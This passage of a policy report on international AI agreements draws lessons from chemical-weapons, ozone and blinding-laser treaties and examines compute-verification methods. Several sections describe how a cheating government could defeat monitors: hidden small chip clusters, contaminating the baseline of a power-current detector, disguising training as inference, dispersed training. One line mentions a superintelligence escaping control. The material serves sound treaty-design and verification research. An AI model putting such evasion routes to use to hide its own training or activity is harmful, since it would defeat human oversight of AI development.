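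Syria did not declare all its chemical weapons when it joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013. It joined to avoid an American attack, weeks after rockets filled with the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people near Damascus in August. Syria gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but in April 2017 its air force attacked the town of Khan Shaykhun with sarin, killing more than 80 people. Russia used its Security Council veto to end the international investigation that blamed the Syrian government.

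*Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), a set of case studies for designers of AI agreements, concludes from Syria's case that an inspectorate that can only report violations to the Security Council may be blocked by political deadlock. The convention's members eventually bypassed the veto. In 2018 they voted to let the OPCW itself name those responsible for attacks, and in 2021 they suspended Syria's voting rights. These steps made responsibility harder to deny, but they came after the attack on Khan Shaykhun and did little to change the Syrian government's behaviour. After rebels overthrew President Assad in December 2024, a new government let inspectors search for hidden weapons.

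Russia's record shows the same weakness. In September 2017 the OPCW confirmed that Russia had destroyed all the chemical weapons it had declared. Five months later, attackers used Novichok, a Soviet-designed nerve agent, against a former Russian spy in the English city of Salisbury. In July 2026 Britain imposed sanctions on seven Russian scientists and two laboratories over that attack and the poisoning of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Britain Sanctions Russian Scientists Behind Chemical Attacks* (2026). Individual governments have imposed most of the penalties that the convention's own institutions could not.

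Chemical weapons inspectors have done well against the thousands of tonnes an army would need to fight a war, but poorly against the few grams an assassin needs. This record is more encouraging for AI if a dangerous project would need a lot of equipment.

### The ozone layer: substitutes, trade and money

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases common in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, would destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. The Nordic countries proposed international controls in 1983. In 1985 governments signed the Vienna Convention, which set no limits on CFCs. Later that year British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. The Montreal Protocol, agreed in 1987 and in force from January 1989, required members to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century.

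The Montreal Protocol now covers more than 100 chemicals, and every country has joined it, according to *World Ozone and Climate Treaty Needs More Eyes on the Sky* (Doniger, Fralick and Kaur, 2025). Members have phased out about 99 percent of the ozone-depleting chemicals it lists. Scientists expect the ozone layer to return to its 1980 state over most of the world by about 2040 and over Antarctica by about 2066. IISD's *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy* estimates that the two ozone agreements prevent two million cases of skin cancer a year.

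Chemists could replace CFCs in uses such as refrigerating food and cleaning circuit boards. DuPont, the largest producer, had cut back its search for alternatives in the early 1980s because customers would not pay more for them. In 1986 it said it could have substitutes ready in about five years if regulation created a market. The company could then sell the replacements, so it had less reason to fight the ban. Some of these replacements were greenhouse gases that the Kigali Amendment now limits.

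**Trade measures.** Members of the Montreal Protocol may not trade in the controlled chemicals with countries outside it, and the original text also provided for bans on products containing them. These rules gave outsiders more reason to join as membership grew. For example, a country that earns $50 million a year by exporting refrigerators might save $10 million by staying outside and using cheap CFCs. If members buy a tenth of its exports, a trade ban costs it $5 million and it stays out. Once they buy more than a fifth, it does better to join. The Climate Leadership Council's *An International Climate Success Story* counts trade measures among the main reasons for the protocol's success.

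China and India at first refused to join the Montreal Protocol because richer countries had caused most of the damage to the ozone layer. The treaty gave poorer members ten extra years to cut their use of ozone-depleting chemicals, and in 1990 the parties created a fund to cover the additional cost of converting their factories. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The fund has provided more than $4 billion over three decades, or roughly $130 million a year, a low cost for changing a worldwide industry.

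Enforcement of the Montreal Protocol is gentle: members that miss their targets normally get help to catch up, and the World Bank notes that they can lose their rights under the treaty only in extreme cases. The most serious known breach came to light in 2018, when scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11 were rising although production should have ended in 2010. Using measurements from South Korea and Japan, scientists traced roughly 60 percent of the increase, with a wide margin of error, to two provinces in eastern China. The Chinese authorities cracked down on illegal factories, and emissions soon fell.

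The outcome was good, but the announcement came about five years after the extra emissions began. The monitoring stations also belonged to scientific networks outside the treaty, and Doniger and colleagues warn that the protocol depends on governments continuing to fund such monitoring.

Some economists doubt that the protocol caused the first cuts in CFCs. James Murdoch and Todd Sandler argued in 1997 that many countries reduced emissions in the late 1980s because it suited them, and would have done so without a treaty. This is plausible for rich countries, which had the most to gain from protecting their citizens from skin damage and had companies ready to sell the substitutes. It is a weaker explanation for the later phase-out in poorer countries, many of which converted their factories with money from the fund.

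### Blinding lasers: a ban before the weapon

By the 1980s several armies were developing lasers that could burn a soldier's retina from a distance. Sweden and Switzerland called for a ban at a Red Cross conference in 1986. The International Committee of the Red Cross then brought together eye doctors, lawyers and military experts, who explained that the injury would usually be permanent and untreatable. The United States resisted a ban until the Pentagon dropped its objections in September 1995. Governments adopted the ban a month later, as a protocol to an existing convention on inhumane weapons, and it entered into force in July 1998.

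The Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons prohibits laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness to the naked eye. Armies may still use lasers to measure distances, guide bombs, destroy cameras or dazzle people temporarily. This narrow definition made the ban easy to accept. The United States cancelled one portable laser weapon in 1995, and China, which had been offering another for sale, later stopped making it. There is no confirmed case of an army using a banned laser weapon in war, although the protocol has no inspections or penalties.

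The protocol on blinding lasers probably stopped a modestly useful weapon from becoming normal equipment. Armies gave up little, because a rifle can stop a soldier more reliably than a laser, which fails in smoke and fog. But they were spending money on these weapons when the campaign against them began, and the Pentagon changed its policy under public pressure.

### What triggers an agreement, and how long it takes

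The times in this table run from the first formal proposal by a government to the treaty's entry into force.

| Agreement | Trigger | Years | Inspections | Penalties | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention | American decision to disarm | 7 (1968–1975) | None | Complaint to the Security Council | No open possessors; vast secret Soviet programme |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Iraqi gas attacks; end of the Cold War | 25 (1972–1997) | Regular visits; challenge inspections, never used | Loss of rights; trade limits; referral to the UN | Declared stockpiles destroyed; attacks in Syria and with Novichok |
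| Montreal Protocol | Scientists' warnings; Antarctic ozone hole | 6 (1983–1989) | None; national reports and outside air monitoring | Loss of rights; trade bans on non-members | About 99% of the ozone-depleting chemicals phased out |
| Protocol on blinding lasers | Red Cross campaign | 12 (1986–1998) | None | None | No confirmed use in war |

Governments reached several of these agreements without a recent disaster to prompt them. The chemical weapons treaty best fits the common view that governments regulate a danger only after a disaster, but even in that case Moscow had accepted intrusive inspections before Halabja. The ozone hole was alarming, but it had not caused sudden mass deaths, and scientists had not yet proved that CFCs caused it when diplomats signed the Montreal Protocol. Biological weapons and blinding lasers had caused no recent catastrophe before governments banned them.

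In each case, however, negotiators had something more familiar than a forecast to consider. Diplomats negotiating the ban on biological weapons remembered gas warfare, and anyone can imagine going blind. Superintelligence has no such precedent, though incidents like the July break-in at Hugging Face may begin to provide one. These treaties show that agreement is possible without a disaster, but they are all negotiations that succeeded. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the same convention that produced the laser ban, and by the end of 2025 they had not agreed to prohibit them. Disasters do not guarantee agreement either. Talks on a treaty to reduce plastic pollution collapsed in August 2025, according to Utrecht University's *Global environmental treaties are paralysed*, even though the damage is visible on beaches around the world.

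A government that formally proposed a treaty in December 2026 could expect it to enter into force around the end of 2032 on the fastest of these timetables, and around the end of 2051 on the slowest. Whether this is soon enough depends on which forecast of AI progress is right. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, November 2026) says that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will likely arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) reports a median expert forecast of 2050 for AI that beats most professionals at nearly all non-physical work, assuming that it happens this century.

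If the institute's panel is right, there is time for an ordinary negotiation, and perhaps for a second attempt if the first fails. If the AI Futures Project is right, even the Montreal timetable is about five years too slow. Al Ramiah and colleagues also warn of danger thresholds in 2027 or 2028, but their estimate comes from some of the same forecasters, so it is not independent support. Almost everyone has recently forecast slower progress than occurred, which is a reason to plan for the shorter period.

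Governments can act faster than the table suggests, because much of that time was spent waiting for a major power to change its position. In 1963 the treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere entered into force four months after President Kennedy announced new talks, though diplomats had been discussing a ban for years. The Chernobyl notification treaty was similarly quick because a text already existed. Ratification still takes time, and the agreements in the table took from 16 months to more than four years to enter into force after signing or adoption. Negotiators in a hurry would therefore need a treaty that applied provisionally from the day of signature.

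### A review of 224 studies

A handful of cases cannot show how well treaties work on average. Steven Hoffman and colleagues tried to measure this in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (2022). They searched 11 databases and 24,096 records and found 224 studies that estimated the effects of treaties statistically, as Hoffman recounts in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*. Only about 82 of the studies gave enough detail to combine, according to an interview with his co-author Mathieu Poirier, Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*

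The studies measured outcomes ranging from child labour to trade flows. To compare them, the team converted each result into a Z-statistic by dividing the estimated effect by its standard error, a measure of uncertainty. They then pooled the results for each policy area and tested whether treaties with particular features did better.

One research team found that only treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. The average effect of treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian matters, shipping and security was indistinguishable from zero. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child was associated with more child labour, while one of the largest beneficial effects on child labour came from a trade agreement.

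For treaties outside trade and finance, enforcement was the only design feature associated with better results. Poirier defines it as the possibility of a specific sanction from a court, committee or other legal authority. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference. Poirier and Hoffman conclude in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that new treaties without enforcement are unlikely to be worth the effort unless they concern trade or finance.

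Treaties with fewer negotiators also seemed to do better, perhaps because talks among many countries weaken the text until everyone can accept it. This favours a bargain between the United States and China over one that starts with all 193 members of the United Nations. The team found the largest effects in studies that measured from signature, much smaller ones in studies that measured from ratification, and none in studies that measured from entry into force. Hoffman thinks the negotiations change how governments behave. A simpler possibility is that governments change their policies first and sign once they have little left to do.

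These findings deserve some weight because nobody had previously brought the research together, but they do not establish that most treaties fail. The analysis covers 53 of the world's 250,000 treaties, or about 0.02 percent. Poirier and Hoffman write that many treaties have "either not worked or have been insufficiently studied". Policymakers need to know which is true of a particular treaty, and they cannot tell from the average.

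Security treaties are particularly hard to study statistically because they concern rare events and few countries. If 40 countries joined a weapons ban and 40 similar ones did not, two members and four non-members might go on to build the weapon. Chance alone would often produce such a gap, so the difference would not be statistically significant even if the ban had stopped two countries from arming.

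The agreements in the table are also hard to study for other reasons. Every country belongs to the Montreal Protocol, so researchers can no longer compare members with outsiders. Nobody seems to use blinding lasers, including countries that haven't joined the protocol banning them. A database compiled in 1985 could easily have recorded the Soviet Union as complying with the Biological Weapons Convention, because its weapons program was secret.

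The method also has a weakness, because a Z-statistic reflects the amount of data as well as the size of an effect. If two studies find the same effect but one has 100 times as many observations, the larger study's Z will be about ten times as large unless analysts correct for this. Trade economists have figures for thousands of pairs of countries over many years, while researchers on germ warfare have a few dozen uncertain cases, so without a correction the comparison favors trade treaties.

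As with the nuclear treaty, the results for human-rights treaties also depend on which governments join. A repressive government may sign to win praise, which would make the treaty look harmful even if it had no effect. *Experimentally Testing the Effectiveness of Human Rights Treaties* calls it incredibly difficult to establish effects by observing countries, and describes how researchers have turned to experiments. *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005) argues that a treaty can attract governments that already intended to comply and still restrain them later, so evidence that willing countries joined does not show that the treaty was useless.

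The same doubt applies to enforcement, because governments may agree to penalties mainly when they already intend to obey. If so, adding penalties to a treaty that its members dislike would achieve less than the review suggests. Countries have obeyed the laser protocol even though it has no penalties, and the threat of losing its vote did not deter Syria. The broader conclusion that penalties help is still plausible, because the Montreal Protocol's trade bans gave reluctant countries a reason to join that a complaints procedure could not have.

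### How far AI resembles the successes

The blinding-laser treaty and the Montreal Protocol banned or restricted things people could manage without. To a lesser extent, this was also true of the removal of chemical arsenals, which modern armies no longer needed. Superintelligence would be harder to give up because its main attraction is that nothing else could do the same work. A ban on it would have to rest on leaders' fear of losing control.

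AI is closer to the ozone case in its small number of suppliers. A few chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, and even fewer companies can make the most advanced AI chips. Members of an AI agreement could refuse to sell chips to outsiders, as Scher and colleagues propose, which would hurt outsiders more as membership grew. This would work on latecomers but not on the United States, whose companies design the leading chips, and it would work less and less on China as its own chip industry improved. The biggest CFC producers wanted the ozone protocol and did not have to be forced to join.

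American leadership mattered to all these agreements. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, nine years before the Montreal Protocol, and Nixon renounced biological weapons before there was a treaty banning them. On AI, the United States currently opposes new international bodies and relies on voluntary commitments. Its position could change quickly, as it did on blinding lasers in 1995, but an AI treaty could not get far without that change.

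An AI agreement would also need to change with the technology. Members of the Montreal Protocol can vote by a two-thirds majority to speed up cuts in chemicals the treaty already lists, and the decision binds every member without new ratification. They used this power repeatedly, and by 1996 richer countries had to end nearly all production of the CFCs that the original text required them only to cut by half. A similar rule could let members of an AI agreement lower limits on compute as algorithms improve.

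Raising the limits again would be harder. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) reviews eight arms-control and environmental agreements, including those on biological weapons and the ozone layer, and finds that none sets out conditions for ending it. Such conditions were unnecessary because nobody expects CFCs or anthrax bombs to become safe. AI might become safe if alignment research succeeds, and governments may refuse to sign a limit with no clear way out. Finke recommends a fixed period during which a new organisation works out what developers must show before the limits are loosened. This would make a treaty easier to sign, but companies that stood to profit would press the organisation to set a low standard.

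Wide membership protects an agreement against changes of government. *Global Climate Policy Durability Amid American Backtracking* predicts that American hostility to climate agreements will damage the Montreal system significantly but not fatally, because other countries can keep it going. A pact between only the United States and China would end if either left.

On this record, governments are more likely to agree on narrow bans than on a general limit. A rule that no AI system may launch a nuclear weapon without a human decision would resemble the laser protocol, because it names a specific act that most people find repugnant and requires armies to give up little. It would do nothing to stop a company from losing control of a more capable model. A limit on training would address that danger directly, but it would have fewer of the advantages that helped the Montreal Protocol and would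 be harder to monitor. Scientists in South Korea could detect illegal CFC production hundreds of kilometres away because some of the gas escaped into the air, whereas the heat from a data centre does not show what its chips are computing.

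## Can compliance with an AI agreement be checked?

Without special equipment, someone standing beside the machines in a data centre could not tell whether they were training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. Before governments relied on an AI treaty for their security, they would want to know what inspectors could find out and how often a cheat would fool them.

### What an inspector would need to know

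An inspector needs to know where the advanced AI chips are, what they are running, and whether anyone is continuing forbidden research elsewhere. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), assumes that companies and governments first declare their chips and what they use them for. The inspector then has to establish that the declared work took place as described, that it obeyed the rules, that the same chips did nothing else, and that nobody has a hidden data centre.

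A government that wanted to cheat would need to defeat only one of these checks. If inspectors would catch 90 percent of false declarations but only 20 percent of hidden data centres, the government would build a hidden data centre and face a 20 percent risk of discovery.

### Why a limit on chips supports a limit on training

The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted bans training above 10^24 operations and allows no more than 16 H100 chips in one place outside monitored sites. The limit on chips is what makes the limit on training enforceable. Take a chip that can do 10^15 operations a second but achieves only 40 percent of that in practice, because it spends time waiting for data:

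10^24 ÷ (10^15 × 0.4) = 2.5 × 10^9 chip-seconds, or about 79 chip-years

A thousand H100 chips would finish the run in about 29 days, and 16 would need almost five years. An H100 can work about twice as fast with less precise arithmetic, which cuts the time for 16 chips to about two and a half years. Inspectors cannot watch every computer, but if every cluster of more than 16 chips is monitored, anyone else can break the training limit only by running a small cluster for years or by secretly combining several.

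The treaty's limit is much stricter than most verification researchers have planned for. Baker and colleagues aim to catch projects that use thousands of chips for several months. Five thousand chips running for three months would do about 1.6 × 10^25 operations, 16 times the limit. If inspectors could account for 99 percent of the work in a data centre with 100,000 chips, the remaining 1 percent would equal the output of 1,000 chips, enough to break the limit in a month. Nuclear inspectors have a similar problem at large plutonium plants, where a small measurement error can exceed the amount needed for a bomb.

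### Finding the chips

Large data centres are hard to hide because they need conspicuous cooling equipment. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites a program that recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in a sample of satellite images but missed all four smaller ones. (A GPU is the type of chip that does most AI work.) The last column of this table uses the chip speed from the example above.

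| H100 chips | Power | Cooling equipment seen from above | Time to reach 10^24 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual on a building of that size | 3 days |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those on a hospital or supermarket | 29 days |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning; the whole site fits in a 12-metre container | 9.5 months |

A site too small for satellites to detect could therefore break the treaty. Electricity records would not help much, since millions of ordinary businesses use as much power as the smallest site in the table. If a government concealed its chips, Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips. Their figures come from public research, and intelligence agencies may do better.

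Tracking chips is more promising than searching for buildings, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends it. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all the most advanced processors, three companies make the special memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors could register each new chip at the factory and later ask to see a random sample. If 1,000 of a country's million registered chips had disappeared, a sample of 3,000 would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them.

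Inspectors could make some of these checks remotely. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes timing how long a chip takes to answer a message from a trusted server. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes less than 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,000 kilometres of the server. This method is less well established than physical inspection, but it is less intrusive because it reveals little about the chip's owner. It fails if someone extracts the secret key that identifies the chip and uses it elsewhere.

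The chips that companies have already sold are a bigger problem. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner, but had identified the buildings housing only 15 percent of them. They expect about a million chips to remain unaccounted for even after further tracing. About a thousand of those would be enough for the 29-day run. According to *Tracking AI Chips*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, smugglers already move AI chips on a large scale despite American export controls.

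### Six layers of checks

Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of verification but do not estimate how long each would take to build. The first three layers are technical and the other three rely on people. Scher and Thiergart judged in November 2024 that inspectors could start visiting data centres immediately, that engineers could design and test one kind of monitoring device in under two years, and that most other technical methods needed years of research. The times given below for the human layers are rough guesses.

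| Layer | What it could reveal | Secrets at risk | Readiness | Time to build |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security features inside AI chips | Which program, model and data a chip used | Chip designs; models and data if the protection fails | On sale in early forms, probably hackable | Years, and perhaps new chips |
| Taps on the network between chips | Traffic that does not fit the declared work | Models, data and code in transit | Designs and research prototypes | Under two years for one device; longer for the strongest taps |
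| Sensors for power, heat and similar signals | Activity or electricity use that the declared work does not explain | Little from the sensors; models and data when inspectors repeat the work | Small laboratory tests | Years |
| Whistleblower programmes | Any violation that employees know about | Whatever employees might disclose | Nearly ready | Months |
| Interviews with staff | Contradictions in an organisation's account | Answers that stray beyond the agreed subject | Nearly ready | Months |
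| National intelligence | Any violation, including hidden sites | Anything spies can reach | In use | Already exists in major states |

Security features inside the chip offer the most detail about the jobs it runs. The manufacturer builds the chip so that it starts only with approved software, and this software signs a record of every job. The inspector must trust hardware that the suspected government owns and may have made. Intel reported that researchers found 55 weaknesses in 2024 in comparable security features from Intel and AMD. Owners cannot repair a flaw in the hardware itself, so fixing it would mean replacing the chips. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

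A network tap avoids this problem because it is a separate device that both sides can examine. It copies a random sample of the data passing between chips, and inspectors compare the sample with the declared job. The most thorough taps would require new networking equipment beside each chip. Scher and Thiergart thought that a FlexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantee), a secure processor attached to an existing AI chip, could be ready within two years, but grants for this research totalled only $4.1 million in 2024. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a network check that needs no processor trusted by both sides, though the check cannot find undeclared data centres.

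Sensors estimate the chips' total computing from further away, and inspectors rerun random pieces of the declared work on a separate, secure cluster. If the declared jobs account for only part of the electricity used, or ran much more slowly than they should have, the chips may also have been doing undeclared work.

### What tests have found

Sensors have done well in small tests. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a current sensor to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded the current for 23.4 hours. Permitted work was idling and inference (running a finished model). A detection program was trained only on the electrical pattern of this work and raised an alarm at anything else. On the test day, it caught all 188 scored episodes of training hidden among permitted work, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm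 in 8.8 hours.

This shows that power measurements can reveal hidden training on a cooperative test bench. The model had only 168 million weights, very few by current standards, and nobody adapted the hidden training to evade the detector. Two other teams, whose 2026 results Kimpson summarises, taught their programs to recognise training as well as permitted work. The programs reached 97 and 98 percent accuracy in ordinary conditions, but in one study detection fell to 43 percent against an unfamiliar disguise. Detection also fell in the other study, then recovered to at least 98 percent after the team added a second test. Kimpson did not test the disguise that had been hardest to detect.

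Kimpson also found that the monitor could fail without warning. If an operator contaminates the recordings that define permitted work, the monitor may treat forbidden training as normal. Inspectors would therefore have to watch those recordings being made and regularly run some forbidden training themselves to check that the monitor detects it.

False alarms could also become a serious burden. At one every 8.8 hours per chip, a data centre with 1,000 chips would produce about 2,700 a day. That rate is unreliable because it is based on a single alarm, and inspectors could require several signals to agree before investigating. But even a correct alarm in this test shows only that the chip did something undeclared, which might be an innocent mistake.

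Mathematical proofs may eventually replace some of this guesswork. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, a system for proving that a particular model produced a particular answer. Anthropic suggests that such proofs could help check compliance with a slowdown. The proofs would be very convincing evidence that a company did the work it declared, but they could not show that it did nothing else.

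### What people can reveal

A large secret project depends on many people keeping quiet. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to its GPT-4 model, and Google listed 1,254 for Gemini. If each of 1,000 people had a 0.3 percent chance of reporting a violation, there would be a 95 percent chance that at least one of them did. With 50 people, the chance would be 14 percent. As AI takes over more of the research, a forbidden project may need fewer people. A government could also choose people who were unlikely to talk.

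Baker and colleagues propose letting employees see some of what their employer has declared, so they can recognise a lie, and giving all of them regular private meetings with inspectors. If everyone attends, a meeting does not identify anyone as an informer. Interviews can also expose lies by employees who do not want to inform, because a large group has trouble keeping a false story consistent. Better lie detectors would help, but Baker and colleagues do not recommend developing them because governments could abuse them.

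Intelligence agencies can look for violations without the other side's permission. A defector revealed the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme when there were no inspectors to find it. But an agency that publishes its evidence may expose its source, and if it keeps the evidence secret, many countries would refuse to take its word after the mistaken intelligence about Iraq in 2003.

### Transparency and secrecy

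An inspection detailed enough to reassure one country may reveal something the other badly wants to protect. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that this conflict helps explain why arms control is so rare. Daley (2026) recalls in *Proving the Negative* that in early 1963 the American and Soviet positions on a complete ban on nuclear tests differed mainly over the number of inspections a year on each other's territory. Washington wanted seven, and Moscow, which regarded inspections as spying, offered three. That summer they settled for a ban on tests in the air, in space and under water, which each could detect from outside the other's territory.

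AI companies have much to keep secret, including model weights, training methods and customers' data. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* sketches one way to check their work without making them hand over these secrets. The operator stores a full record of what its chips did and gives the inspector a short digital fingerprint of the record. If anyone altered the record, the fingerprint would no longer match. The inspector later picks random parts of the record, and the operator puts them into a sealed computer, which releases only an answer in a form both sides have agreed on.

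Limiting the size of that answer protects long secrets better than short ones. Suppose the sealed computer may release 1,000 bits a day. A model with a trillion weights, stored at eight bits each, would take about 22 million years to leak. A one-page, 2,000-character description of a new training method could leak in 16 days. Companies would therefore need to check what the answers contain as well as how long they are.

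A register of data centres would also be a list of targets. Baker and colleagues note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were despite the same danger. Governments may find disclosing locations harder to accept if the treaty permits attacks on data centres, as the treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues does.

### How better algorithms weaken the limits

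If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold each year, as Scher and colleagues assume, then after three years a developer could stay within the limit of 10^24 operations and train a model that once took 27 times as much compute. The limit on chips would weaken equally fast. Sixteen chips that originally needed five years to match a model trained with 10^24 operations could then do it in about 67 days. To bring that time back to five years, the treaty would have to lower its limit from 16 chips to less than one.

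In a widely used 2024 estimate, Anson Ho and colleagues found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had halved about every 8 months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. The table applies this range over three years.

| Time for the compute needed to halve | Fall in one year | After three years, 10^24 operations achieve what once took | Time for 16 chips to match the original 10^24 model |
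|---|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 1.8-fold | 6 × 10^24 | 10 months |
| 8 months | 2.8-fold | 2.3 × 10^25 | 80 days |
| 5 months | 5.3-fold | 1.5 × 10^26 | 12 days |

Their data end in 2023. The pace is probably faster now that AI does part of the research, so the bottom row deserves at least as much attention as the middle one. But Hans Gundlach and colleagues found in 2025 that efficiency had improved much more slowly for small models than for large ones. If that still holds, a small hidden cluster would gain less than the table suggests.

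Baker and colleagues accept that no fixed limit on compute can prevent violations indefinitely. They see verification as a way to monitor frontier AI while society prepares defences against new abilities before those abilities spread. This is a reasonable aim for hacking or biological misuse, but it is less useful against a superintelligence that might escape control, because there may be no adequate defence to prepare.

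An agreement could instead restrict the research that makes training more efficient, but this research is harder to observe than training itself. According to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), a cheat might develop forbidden methods on a small secret cluster and then use them in a larger, monitored training run. Inspectors could look for unfamiliar methods and data in the monitored run, but they would miss anyone whose secret cluster was large enough for the final run too. They would also struggle to tell whether someone was using a permitted model for restricted research.

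### Would overlapping checks deter a cheat?

Many researchers are optimistic about verification. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, 2025) presents some approaches as workable, and Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that outsiders can verify and audit limits on frontier development. Their case does not require any single method to be perfect, because six independent layers that each had a 40 percent chance of catching a violation would together catch it about 95 percent of the time.

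The layers are less independent than this calculation assumes. A hidden site has no taps or sensors, and its chips may be too old to have the right security features. That leaves the three human layers, which together would catch 78 percent of violations if each kept the same detection rate. If the government kept the team small and loyal, so that each layer had a 10 percent chance of detecting a violation, the combined chance would fall to 27 percent. That might deter a government that expected a modest gain from cheating and a severe penalty, but probably not one that expected to dominate the world.

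Dispersed computing makes compliance harder to check, because several sites with a few thousand chips each can train one model together over the internet. Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting the capacity of connections between groups of, say, 128 chips. Chips running a trained model send out mostly text, while chips training a model together have to exchange updates to its weights. If a group's connection could carry only the 400 kilobytes a second it needed for text, sending a single 200-gigabyte update would take almost six days, and training takes thousands of updates. The limit would seriously hamper ordinary training across sites, but it would be less effective against methods that send smaller or less frequent updates.

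Permitted and forbidden uses can also look alike. In reinforcement learning, for example, developers have a model generate answers, then adjust it to produce more of the successful ones. The model spends much of that time generating answers, just as it does when serving customers. *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification* (Lui 2026) distinguishes two ways of dealing with this. Inspectors could check that chips only run approved finished models, which would support a complete halt to training. Or they could check that training stays within limits, which is technically harder but lets some training continue. *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario for slowing AI down that the AI Futures Project released in July (Larsen 2026, *Plan A*), would start with the first check and add the second later. The draft by Scher and colleagues would need the second from the beginning, since it allows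 supervised training below 10^24 operations.

The sceptics have a stronger case about small sites and more efficient algorithms than about the largest projects. Training a frontier model today takes tens of thousands of chips, a great deal of power and many suppliers, and a government that tried to hide this for months would run a serious risk of discovery. If a treaty were signed soon, its parties could therefore probably detect an attempt to continue the present race at full scale. It would be much harder for them to be confident that nobody had secretly trained a model using slightly more than 10^24 operations.

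### What demonstration would settle the matter

Nuclear verification improved because governments paid for experiments that tried to defeat it. In the 1960s the American research programme Project Vela developed satellites and earthquake sensors to detect nuclear explosions. In 1966 it set off a small nuclear device in a cavity inside a Mississippi salt dome to see how well a country could muffle a secret test. The cavity made the signal about 70 times weaker, so negotiators knew how large a hidden explosion they might miss.

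AI verification needs a similar experiment. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, a paper by the company that supplied Kimpson's test equipment, cites Project Vela as an inspiration. It calls for a red team to try to defeat the system, with authority over the test plan and a duty to publish failures. The company would gain from more spending on verification, but it also proposes a test that could publicly expose flaws in its own products.

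A convincing trial would use several thousand chips of different types, running real commercial work for months. One team with the skills of a major intelligence agency would try to hide training runs of various sizes, and another would try to steal planted secrets through the monitoring equipment. The inspectors would not know whether or when anyone was cheating. The results would have to include the smallest run the inspectors reliably caught, the number of false alarms and how much secret information leaked. A separate exercise could test the search for undeclared chips by having a friendly government hide a known number of them.

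American and Chinese officials would both have to believe the results, so each side should help design the trial and supply part of the red team. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), Chinese and Western scholars are already discussing how the two countries could do such research together. They caution that the methods vary in maturity and need more testing.

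Data centres could keep running permitted models under supervision if the monitors passed tests at the scale a treaty needed to control. If they failed, governments could still enforce a halt at known sites by cutting the power, which an inspector can confirm without seeing any code. In *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*, the blogger David (in Somerville) (2026), who claims no expertise, concludes that a pause agreed today would probably mean cutting the power. Koopmanschap and Barten likewise treat a complete shutdown as the reliable last resort. Better verification would therefore let countries that kept a treaty give up much less, but finding undeclared chips would take more than monitors in known data centres.

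## How well regulators have controlled hazardous industries and research

National regulators have an easier job than treaty inspectors, but the companies they oversee nearly always know their products better than the regulators do. Regulators of aircraft, nuclear reactors and biology laboratories have worked with this disadvantage for decades. Their success has depended largely on whether they could see the hazard for themselves, whether they could stop the activity, and whether accidents were small enough for people to survive and learn from.

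### How flying became safe

Before airlines can carry passengers in a new type of aircraft, its manufacturer needs a certificate from a regulator such as the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The manufacturer has to use calculations, ground tests and test flights to show that the design meets detailed standards. For a large airliner, a failure that would destroy the aircraft should happen no more than about once in a billion flying hours.

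Nobody can test this directly, because it would take 1,000 aircraft flying day and night for 114 years. Engineers instead calculate it from the known failure rates of individual parts. If a system has two independent sensors and each fails once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours. The method works as long as the parts are independent and the regulator knows which failures are dangerous.

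When an aircraft crashes, a body separate from the regulator investigates, since the regulator's own mistakes may have contributed. In the United States this is the National Transportation Safety Board, fully independent since 1975. It can demand records and publish its findings, but it cannot make rules or impose fines. Under international rules, the purpose of an investigation is to prevent further accidents, not to assign blame.

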